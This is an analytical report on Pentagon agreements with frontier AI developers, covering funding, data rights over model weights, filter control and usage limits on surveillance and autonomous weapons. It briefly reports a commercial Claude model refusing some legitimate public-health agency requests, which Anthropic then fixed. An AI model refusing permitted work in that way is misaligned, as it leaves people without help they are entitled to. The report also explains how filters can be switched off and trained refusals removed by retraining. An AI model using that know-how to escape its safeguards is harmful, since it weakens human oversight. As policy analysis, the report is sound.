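The redacted passages might settle some of this. The parties added deliverables as the project went on, and the government redacted their descriptions before release, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. Biddle found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but that is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because their classified agreements, where one would expect to find it, were still to come.

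Under the parent statute for OT agreements, published on govinfo, the Freedom of Information Act cannot be used for five years to force the release of proposals and business or technical information that companies submit in confidence while seeking an award. This protection makes companies more willing to bid, but outsiders may not learn what a developer offered until long after the prototype is over.

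### Where the $200 million went

Each agreement has a $200 million ceiling, which is the most the Department can spend under it without raising the limit. Headlines often treated this figure as the agreement's price, but the ceiling does not oblige the Department to spend anything. Money becomes a legal commitment only when officials obligate it, which means setting aside funds from Congress for a particular piece of work. The Department pays later, usually when the company has delivered something.

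The Department obligated $1,999,998 to each developer when it made the awards, using its fiscal 2025 research budget. The HigherGov entries show almost no change since then, though three of them are old.

| Developer | Name on the award | Obligated | Entry last updated | Agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |
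| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |

The total is just under $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling. Each developer's share is about what DARPA paid each team that advanced from the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge. The Department issued xAI's award to AIQ Phase LLC, so a search for the company's usual name could miss it.

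OpenAI's entry is the most informative because it is the most recent. By the end of March 2026, the Department had extended the agreement by a year and added one dollar. OpenAI had by then signed the amendment for classified networks, so the expansion seems to have brought in almost no new money under this agreement. A less publicised deal from October 2025 was worth more. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, gave OpenAI a one-year prototype agreement for "AI platform training" and obligated the full $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov.

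These figures probably understate what the Department has committed to the four companies. The entries for Google, Anthropic and xAI date from a month after the awards, before the classified agreements of 2026, and the Department may pay for some services through other contracts or through integrators. The figures also record only obligations, so they do not show how much cash any developer has received. But they do not support the common impression that the Pentagon gave each company $200 million.

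If $2 million is close to the true figure, it is very little for custom prototypes, regular briefings and scarce engineers' time. In that case, either the developers did much of the work at their own expense, perhaps hoping for larger orders, or much of the listed work had not yet begun. The high ceiling is still valuable to the Department because it can add up to $198 million of work to each agreement without running another competition.

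The CDAO, the office in charge of the agreements, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Existing partnerships continue, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), but the office's website now names only its head and principal deputy. This makes it harder for companies and congressional aides to find out which official manages a particular agreement.

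### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

A passage in the released papers, under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", caused an argument about whether OpenAI had ever agreed to it. The passage listed work that OpenAI was to do on "national security problem sets" and defined mission models as ones that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines a request, typically because its developer has trained it to treat the subject as dangerous.

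A military customer has an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT would not help rank targets for drone strikes. That is a sensible default for the public, but a model that avoids the subject of air strikes would be of limited use to a military analyst. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, instead read the phrase as probably meaning "little or no safeguards". The text fits both readings, because it sets no numerical limit and gives no examples of requests that the model should accept.

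OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Department had proposed the clause in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed agreement did not contain it. The Intercept, however, had requested only signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The clause was in a version of the agreement labelled P00003, and a separate page shows that both sides signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026. The signature does not prove that they agreed to the clause, since a draft and a final text could both have had the same label.

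The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Department needed time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft but was not sure. Tiedeman promised a full explanation and later stopped replying. Days after the first reversal, the Justice Department lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

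Department spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it would also be true if the two sides had signed the clause and later replaced it. OpenAI's version is quite plausible, as negotiators often strike out a customer's first proposal and a records office can easily release the wrong file. Publishing the final text of P00003 would be a simple way to prove OpenAI's version.

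Neither side appears to have done so by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* summarises the limits on classified use, but it covers the later agreement of 27 February. The released copy of the February agreement has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

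## Who owns and can change the model, its weights and the data?

If the Department of Defense wants a model to refuse fewer requests, it can ask the developer to change the model or make the change itself. To do so without the developer, the Department needs both the legal right to alter the model and a copy of its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. It can easily have one without the other. The *DoD IP Guidebook* (2025), which advises the Department's buyers on intellectual property, warns that rights are "useless without delivery". A developer can also install a complete copy of a model on a government computer under a licence that forbids anyone to alter it.

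### How the government gets its rights

In defence contracting, "data rights" are the government's rights to use, change and share the software and technical information that a contractor supplies. The contractor usually keeps ownership and grants the government a licence. Under a standard contract, the scope of that licence depends largely on who paid for development. Department of War buyers have used the current rules since 1 February 2026, under the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. These rules set three levels of government rights for software that is not a commercial product, while commercial software comes with the seller's own licence.

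| Licence | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government | Use, change and release the software for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | Both sides | Use and change it freely inside the government, and share it outside for government work only. After a negotiable period, nominally five years, the rights become unlimited |
| Restricted rights | The contractor | Run it on one computer at a time, modify it and keep backups, and share it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
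| Commercial licence | Normally the contractor | Whatever the seller's licence allows, unless the two sides negotiate more |

Limited rights apply to technical data, such as design drawings, and are the equivalent of restricted rights in software. With a few exceptions, officials may not require bidders to give up rights in privately developed software to win a contract.

Officials apply the funding test to the smallest part of a product that they can practically separate, so different parts of one system can have different licences. The guidebook calls the result "Swiss cheese" data rights. Even if the government paid for most of a system, it may be unable to give a competitor the complete design because one component was privately funded.

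None of these levels applies automatically to the CDAO's 2025 prototypes, because OT agreements leave such rights to negotiation. According to the guidebook, Department spending under an OT agreement also does not count as government funding if the technology later moves to a standard contract. The Department could therefore pay to adapt a model and then buy the finished version under rules that treat the work as privately funded. A manual on contractor data that the Department updated in November 2025 also covers OT agreements, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*. But the manual gives instructions to the Department's own staff and cannot add a term that they left out of a signed agreement.

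### Applying the rules to an AI system

Frontier developers train their general base models, which they later adapt for particular customers, with private money and sell access to the public. Under a standard contract, a base model would therefore normally be commercial software, and the Department would get only the rights in the developer's licence. The definition of commercial software also includes products that need "only minor modification" for a contract. Anthropic supplies national security customers with Claude Gov, a version of Claude with different safeguards, and it is debatable whether its modifications are minor. If they were more than minor, restricted rights would apply to a delivered copy, and the government could modify it.

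Model weights may not count as software. The definition of software includes programs, source code and algorithms but excludes databases, and a file of learned numbers resembles both a program and a database in some ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm article, explains that the existing categories fit model weights badly and sometimes not at all. The restricted rights rule, for example, is written for a program on one computer. A frontier model runs on many processors at once and may serve thousands of people, so the parties would have to agree on wider use.

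Ownership is hardest to settle when a developer trains a model further on military data. If the Department pays for this tuning, it has funded the last and probably cheapest stage of a model built mostly with private money. According to National Law Review, the government might argue that mixed funding gives it broad rights in the whole model, or that the tuned weights are new software developed under the contract. The regulations do not clearly settle either argument.

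The method of tuning could affect who owns the result. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so nobody can identify which part the government bought. Engineers can instead leave the base model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that works alongside it. The two sides could then agree that the government owns the adapter and the developer keeps the base model, although the adapter would be useless without the base model.

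Under a standard contract, if the developer claimed restrictions on tuned weights and the Department disputed them, the Department would normally have to respect those restrictions until any appeal ended. The agency head can override this in urgent or compelling circumstances. Without an override, the model could be out of date before the Department won the right to change it.

In *DIB Adoption of AI for Defense Applications*, the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, asks for regulations to clarify who owns models built with government data. It suggests that companies own them, with licences that recognise what each side contributed. But ownership of a tuned model may be worth less than it appears. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, notes that the Department's data controls prevent vendors from licensing to others any model trained on classified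 or proprietary data. A developer that cannot resell its work has to recover the whole cost from the Department, which makes it harder to agree a price.

Ownership of prompts and outputs is simpler, at least in a proposed contract clause for civilian agencies. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the government would own its data and anything derived from it, while the contractor would keep its base model and would not have to retrain it or change its weights. The software industry group BSA complained that the clause confuses original models with the products that other companies build on them.

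Rules from the White House budget office also stop vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train models for other purposes, so a developer that sees a covered agency's prompts cannot use them to improve its commercial products. If a model has learned from sensitive unclassified data, the agency may have to give the model's answers the same protection as that data, even if it owns them.

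Test sets can belong to either the government or the developer. When the government orders a test under a standard contract, it gets unlimited rights in the resulting test data and analysis, whoever paid for the model. It also gets unlimited rights in any corrections a contractor makes to government-supplied data. Different rules apply to a developer's private collection of test questions. Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* explains that datasets count as databases, and that the Department can use its rights in a database only after delivery. Delivery can happen by accident, for example when auditors get unrestricted access to check for quality or security flaws. A developer that shares its tests to reassure a customer should therefore first agree with the customer on how they may be used.

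The filters around a model are usually separate programs that check requests or answers, while trained refusals are part of the weights. Anyone who runs the surrounding software can switch off a filter in minutes, but removing a trained refusal means retraining the model or using a different version.

### The August 2025 guidance

On 25 August 2025, about six weeks after the last of the four prototype awards, the Department published a 15-page supplement to its guidebook on intellectual property in AI programmes. The lawyer Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, quotes the supplement's list of possible aims. These include keeping a system running "without contractor dependence or vendor lock", retraining models on new data, letting the government or outside partners modify them, and moving them to other platforms or to allies. Others are protecting privately developed technology and balancing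 the value of rights against their cost.

The supplement tells buyers to plan how to secure rights to a model's weights, training data and documentation if a programme will retrain it. It says that weights and related data determine the ability to "modify the model's behavior". Trope counts nine references to retraining and finds that none specifies whether the developer, the Department or one of the developer's competitors will do it. Trope's example is a model that the Department buys for aerial reconnaissance and later retrains to pick targets, contrary to the developer's understanding of the deal.

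That is possible, but the wording also fits routine work. A model that identifies vehicles needs retraining when an enemy fields a new one, which also changes the model's behaviour. The supplement recommends that buyers explain both which rights they want and why, which would help a developer tell the two cases apart. It also acknowledges that buying AI as a service "may add complexity". Frontier models are usually bought this way, because most customers never receive the weights.

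### A filter on a cloud service

Suppose Army engineers are planning to demolish a bridge, and a filter keeps blocking their questions about explosives. Their commander considers the task lawful and wants the filter removed. Whether the commander can get it removed depends mainly on where the model runs and who operates it.

Under OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks, the model runs in a data centre as a cloud service, and military users send it requests over a network. OpenAI says it runs the safety stack, updates the classifiers and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It also says it has not given the Department models without safety training, or put any models on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone).

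Under the agreement, only OpenAI could remove the filter, so anyone who wanted it removed would have to ask the company. OpenAI could refuse because it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. But the agreement also allows the Department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) asks which term prevails if the safeguards block a lawful request. The published extracts do not specify this.

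OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be flexible, since the engineers could try another company's model. Tillipman reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that good models should keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", but expected a rival, probably xAI, to offer whatever the military wanted.

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule also prevents its models from powering fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. This argument is reasonable for weapons that must work without a connection, but weaker for weapons that stay connected or for plans that a cloud model produces and other software carries out. The rule controls where the model runs, so OpenAI still needs its filters and staff to detect what people do with the model's answers.

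### Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System

Much of the military got access to Anthropic's Claude through an integrator, Palantir. US defence and intelligence agencies began using it this way in November 2024, according to Trope. Claude became part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software, which grew out of Project Maven. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

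In this arrangement, the commander's request would go to Palantir, because it holds the military's contract for Maven. If the filter were part of Palantir's own software, Palantir could remove it, and Anthropic might never find out. If Anthropic had supplied the filter, removing it would depend on the commercial agreement between the two companies, and Anthropic could refuse. Removing a trained refusal would almost certainly require Anthropic's help, unless Anthropic had given Palantir the right and the means to retrain Claude. Tillipman points out that when an integrator supplies a model to the military, the developer's direct agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses it.

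A developer may know little about how the military uses its model. In early 2026, the American military reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee later asked a counterpart at Palantir about Claude's role, which suggests that Anthropic could not determine this from its own records, although others at the company may have known more.

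Palantir, the integrator, wants to satisfy its military customer but also needs continued access to good models. It could refuse the commander's request so that it doesn't breach its agreement with Anthropic, or it could replace Claude with a model that does not block the question. Replacing Claude could take a lot of work if Palantir had designed and tested other parts of the system around it.

### Weights on government hardware

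The government can also run a model on its own computers, as Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, does with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had agreed to this local installation before it insisted on cloud-only deployment for the Department.

If the model runs on government hardware, the government's engineers could probably switch off a filter separate from the model. If they could read and write the weights, they could also retrain the model to refuse less. A modest amount of further training is enough to remove many refusals from openly available models. The developer might not learn of either change unless the agreement required the government to report it or gave the developer's staff access. The developer could make the model harder to alter by encrypting the weights or supplying a sealed system that runs the model without exposing them.

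The developer's power to refuse changes to the model would depend mainly on its licence. If a standard contract gave the government restricted rights, the government could modify the copy it held. A commercial licence might forbid this, and under an OT agreement the answer would depend on the terms the parties had agreed. A licence cannot physically prevent modification, so the developer would have to discover the breach and then seek a remedy, probably long after the modified model had been used. The developer could also withhold the next version of the model.

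The officials responsible for the system could still refuse the commander's request to change it, perhaps because they had tested it only with the filter in place. When the system runs on government hardware, the Department makes the decision instead of the company, and how carefully anyone reviews the request depends on the Department's procedures.

### What each side fears

The Department's fear of depending on one supplier predates AI. Trope recounts a 2006 finding by Congress's audit office that the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft at government depots but lacked the necessary technical data rights. Some subcontractors declined to provide the data. The guidebook calls this vendor lock, where a programme's managers discover too late that only one company can do the work. The Department then tends to pay more and get fewer improvements.

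Lock-in can also come from proprietary designs, data formats and connections with other systems that make switching difficult (Larson, Lueck and Soltys, 2026). According to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

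Military planners also worry that a supplier might change a tool in the middle of an operation. Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that the company would disable the system mid-operation. The terms may remove OpenAI's contractual power to do so, but a cloud service gives a developer more technical control than a local copy does. OpenAI can update a classifier at any time, and an update meant to stop one kind of misuse could also block a legitimate question that worked the day before. The Department's fear of sabotage by a supplier later became an issue in the Anthropic litigation.

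Developers have the most to lose if someone copies their weights. A thief, or a customer that breaks its agreement, could run a model that was expensive to train, and could remove its safeguards. Lawful sharing could also hurt developers, because government purpose rights would let the Department give the software to a competitor for government work, subject to a non-disclosure agreement. The five-year wait for unlimited rights does little to protect developers, because most of a frontier model's commercial value lies in its first year or two.

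Developers also fear uses they cannot see. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Department respects the agreed limits, although secret networks can make checking harder. If an integrator stands between the developer and the Department, or the weights are on a government machine, the developer may have to rely on someone else's account of what its model did, and may still be blamed if the model helps to kill the wrong people.

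The Department could reduce its dependence by making models easy to replace, even if it owned no weights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo called for modular systems whose parts the Department can swap at commercial speed. The necessary interfaces and documentation are meant to be available "without prime contractor support", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The memo also directs the CDAO to arrange for new models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release.

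This approach suits frontier AI better than the traditional effort to secure everything needed to maintain one product for decades. A right to retrain a model loses much of its value once a better model appears. The Department can reuse its own tuning data and test sets with the next supplier if it has rights to them and has taken delivery. It would still have to repeat the tuning, and staff might need to rewrite prompts and agents built for the old model.

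Better contract terms could also make sudden withdrawal less likely while leaving the weights with the developer. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests fixing a price in advance for rights that a programme may need later. A cloud agreement could similarly set a notice period, or require the developer to keep one version running unchanged until an operation ends. According to Trope, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company would help it move to other suppliers in an orderly way if their talks failed.

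## Who decides what the model may be used for?

Until 2026, developers and government customers relied mainly on usage policies to settle what a model could be used for. A developer can cut off a customer who breaks its policy. Developers wrote these policies for the general public, so the policies forbid much of what an army does. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bans weapons design, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent.

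### Exceptions for national security customers

Anthropic's policy lets it relax these rules by contract to fit a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", as long as it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate. The company wrote more permissive terms for Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. By January 2026 these terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department. The terms never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

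These limits were purely contractual. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the military's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

The commercial version of Claude caused more trouble. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and the government later cited the episode in court.

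Other developers set different limits. OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", but Gizmodo pointed out that this wording may allow monitoring that the law authorises. Biddle notes that in 2025 Google dropped its own ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance.

### The January 2026 memorandum

In autumn 2025, when defence agencies had been using Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for about a year, the two sides began to discuss putting it on GenAI.mil. Officials then told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

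On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into general policy. His strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also said that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this wording reasonably covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful request also limits the military.

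The Department argues mainly from democratic control. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and officers answer to both. After the talks with Anthropic failed, Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, makes the same case in calmer language, tracing public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections to the people who carry out a mission. On this argument, a company that wants stricter rules should ask Congress for them, as any citizen can.

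The Department also argues that commanders need tools they can rely on in combat. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to any of the restrictions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. Even so, an officer under missile attack could not wait for a supplier to answer the phone. According to emails that The Next Web (2026) described, Michael told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the restrictions were "just not workable" and that the military does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons.

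In his memorandum, Hegseth also tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

Sean Parnell, the Department's chief spokesman, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Department still would not agree to a ban on both, most likely because it objected to the precedent. If one supplier could impose two restrictions beyond those in law, others could impose more.

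### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic eventually accepted most of what the Department wanted but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, giving a different justification for each.

Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law does not protect against this practice if it is legal.

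The objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic offered to work with the Department on improving their reliability, but Amodei said the Department had not accepted. Better technology could therefore remove much of this objection, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

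Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A rule that both sides accept in advance differs from a veto in the middle of a battle, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule covers a particular case. The Department did not want Anthropic to make that decision.

The talks ended over the Department's wish to use Claude to analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and browsing, a more specific issue than either side's public statements suggested. Earlier Pentagon drafts had qualified its promises with phrases such as "as appropriate", according to The Decoder, which drew on reports in The Atlantic and The New York Times. On 27 February Hegseth's team was ready to remove those words, but the Department still wanted to analyse the commercial data. The New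 York Times reported that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that the Department would not use it on unclassified commercial data. Parnell's denial could still be sincere if the Department does not consider the analysis of purchased data to be surveillance.

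### The terms other developers accepted

The Department moved to exclude Anthropic that day and reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours. OpenAI has published extracts from that agreement. The Information, a technology news site, reported the main clauses of Google's agreement, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes its report. The table compares these published terms with what Anthropic asked for.

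| | Anthropic's request, February 2026 | OpenAI, 27 February 2026 | OpenAI's March addition | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | No change | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
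| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | No change | "Should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Safeguards | Anthropic had no means of blocking military use of Claude Gov | OpenAI runs them at its own discretion | No change | Google must help adjust them if the government asks |

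OpenAI's clause on weapons requires human control of a particular weapon only if the Department's own policy does. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It dates the directive on autonomous weapons to 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The full agreement may fix the date for every law and policy it refers to. Whether later changes apply became a practical question in June, when the White House ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days.

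The surveillance clause changed after a public backlash. The February version covered only "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop*, that would have left the Department free to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework the agreement, and on 2 March the company announced new language covering "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Talks with Anthropic had collapsed over the same subject three days earlier.

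A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the quarrel "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's wording restricts the Department less, because it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking.

OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that such a restriction would normally appear in the contract itself. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe that the contract included it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

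Google's terms are weaker. In contracts, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" can be read as advice. The words "without appropriate human oversight and control" could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so mass surveillance might be acceptable if a person supervised it. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and Tom's Hardware reported that the company must help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026) that the company was committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight. If the Department took a different view, these terms would give Google little power to stop it.

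Much less is public about the other agreements for classified networks that the Department announced in May. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had already agreed to "any lawful purpose". For Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Reflection and Oracle, little is public beyond the Department's statement that it would deploy the technology for "lawful operational use", quoted in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical, and whether the Department had offered any of the companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic.

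### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

OpenAI's March addition bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance", but the word "intentionally" and the opening phrase "consistent with applicable laws" both weaken the prohibition.

The word "intentionally" means that using the model for domestic surveillance would not by itself break the agreement. OpenAI would also have to show what the user meant to do. Intelligence agencies distinguish between targeting someone and picking up that person's data while targeting somebody else, which they call incidental collection. An agency may know in advance that this will happen. If an analyst investigating a foreign network ended up with files on 10,000 Americans, the Department could say that none of them was the target. As Tillipman points out, compliance would then depend on how the Department described the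 task rather than on its effects.

The word has an innocent purpose. Without it, one American's name in a foreign document might put the Department in breach, and no intelligence office could work under that rule. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or requiring special procedures when they occur. The extracts OpenAI has published contain neither such a definition nor such a requirement.

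The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might only explain why the prohibition exists, or it might limit the prohibition to what is already illegal. Tillipman prefers the second reading because the rest of the published agreement relies on laws and policies that the Department interprets. OpenAI can argue against that reading by pointing to the next sentence, in which "the Department understands" the limit to cover purchased data. That would be an odd thing to write if the parties had meant only to restate the law.

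### Testing the terms on one case

Suppose the security office at a military base suspects that foreign agents are watching the base. It buys a year of phone location records for the nearby city and asks OpenAI's model to find phones that repeatedly appear near the fence. Nearly all the phones belong to Americans, and the model produces a report on where several hundred of their owners live, work and worship.

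The purchase is realistic. According to The Intercept, the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and its lawyers approved.

The Department's lawyers would interpret the agreement first. They could say that the base bought the records legally and was looking for foreign spies, so it did not deliberately track any American. OpenAI could reply that the March addition names purchased data, and that mapping hundreds of people's homes is tracking, whatever the reason. Both positions are arguable, but the base could go ahead before the dispute was settled.

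OpenAI would first have to find out about the report. It could then terminate the agreement, the remedy it mentions in its public explanation. Termination would withdraw the model from every user under the agreement, including those who had done nothing wrong, and would not undo the report. The government might also resist. The White House's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so a developer that objected too often could lose its government business.

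A formal dispute would take longer. Under a standard contract, the company usually has to keep working while its claim goes through the Contract Disputes Act process. If it wins, it usually gets money, months or years later. Money would not suit this dispute, since OpenAI would have lost none and the people in the report would have no part in the case. In any case, the Act does not cover OT agreements, the type OpenAI signed. The two sides can write their own dispute procedure, which could pause any contested use, but OpenAI has not published one.

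A filter might recognise the request and block it before the model wrote the report. The Department might then insist on its right to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and the published terms do not resolve that conflict. Under the June memorandum, a new filter that blocked lawful work might also count as degrading the system or modifying it without approval. OpenAI could avoid this by clearing each update with the government, but that would give the government a say in the filters.

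Under Anthropic's terms, the base would find the request much harder to defend, but Anthropic would probably never have learned of it. Under Google's terms, the base could argue that the officer who read the report provided human oversight, and Google might have to help relax any filter that blocked the request.

### Contracts, statutes and safeguards

Tillipman calls the American system "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so each developer can have different rules for the same military use. The parties negotiate in private and can change the terms quickly. OpenAI and the Department rewrote their surveillance terms within days, and Altman announced the changes on social media. Unlike most customers, the government can often end a contract for its own convenience.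 Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions instead.

The Department agrees that private companies should not make the rules. So does Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, who told The Intercept that it was worrying for corporations to make wartime decisions that belong to states. The two disagree about whether existing law is enough. In *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an earlier ruling in Anthropic's case, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to decide who should determine what an AI tool can safely do, calling it a question of public policy.

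A statute would apply to every supplier and would not lapse when a contract ended. It would not solve every problem in the example of the base, because government lawyers would still interpret it first, often in secret. Congress might also take years to pass one, and until then a contract may be the only limit on a harmful but legal use. Tillipman makes a strong case against relying on contracts alone, but it does not show that developers should stop asking for restrictions.

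OpenAI responds that it relies on more than the contract. It says it kept its safeguards in place for national security customers, while other developers reduced theirs and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov largely support the comparison with Anthropic. Tillipman also accepts that technical controls may be the most meaningful protection available, because they can prevent a forbidden use before it happens.

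It is uncertain how well OpenAI's filters would catch forbidden uses, and the company's announcement gives no figures. A request and its data may not show their purpose, so a list of coordinates near a fence may look like routine security work. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions", which suggests that the company would be reluctant to block a use the Department insisted was lawful. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", though this was hours after the Department had cut ties with Anthropic.

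### The draft clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. Contracting officers would have had to include the draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in contracts for AI. It would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Tillipman, it would also have prohibited systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

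GSA received many objections and published a second draft on 17 June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version scales back the broad licence. It also requires the government to give a company written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating its contract for cause. GSA planned a public listening session for 14 July, according to another law firm's alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

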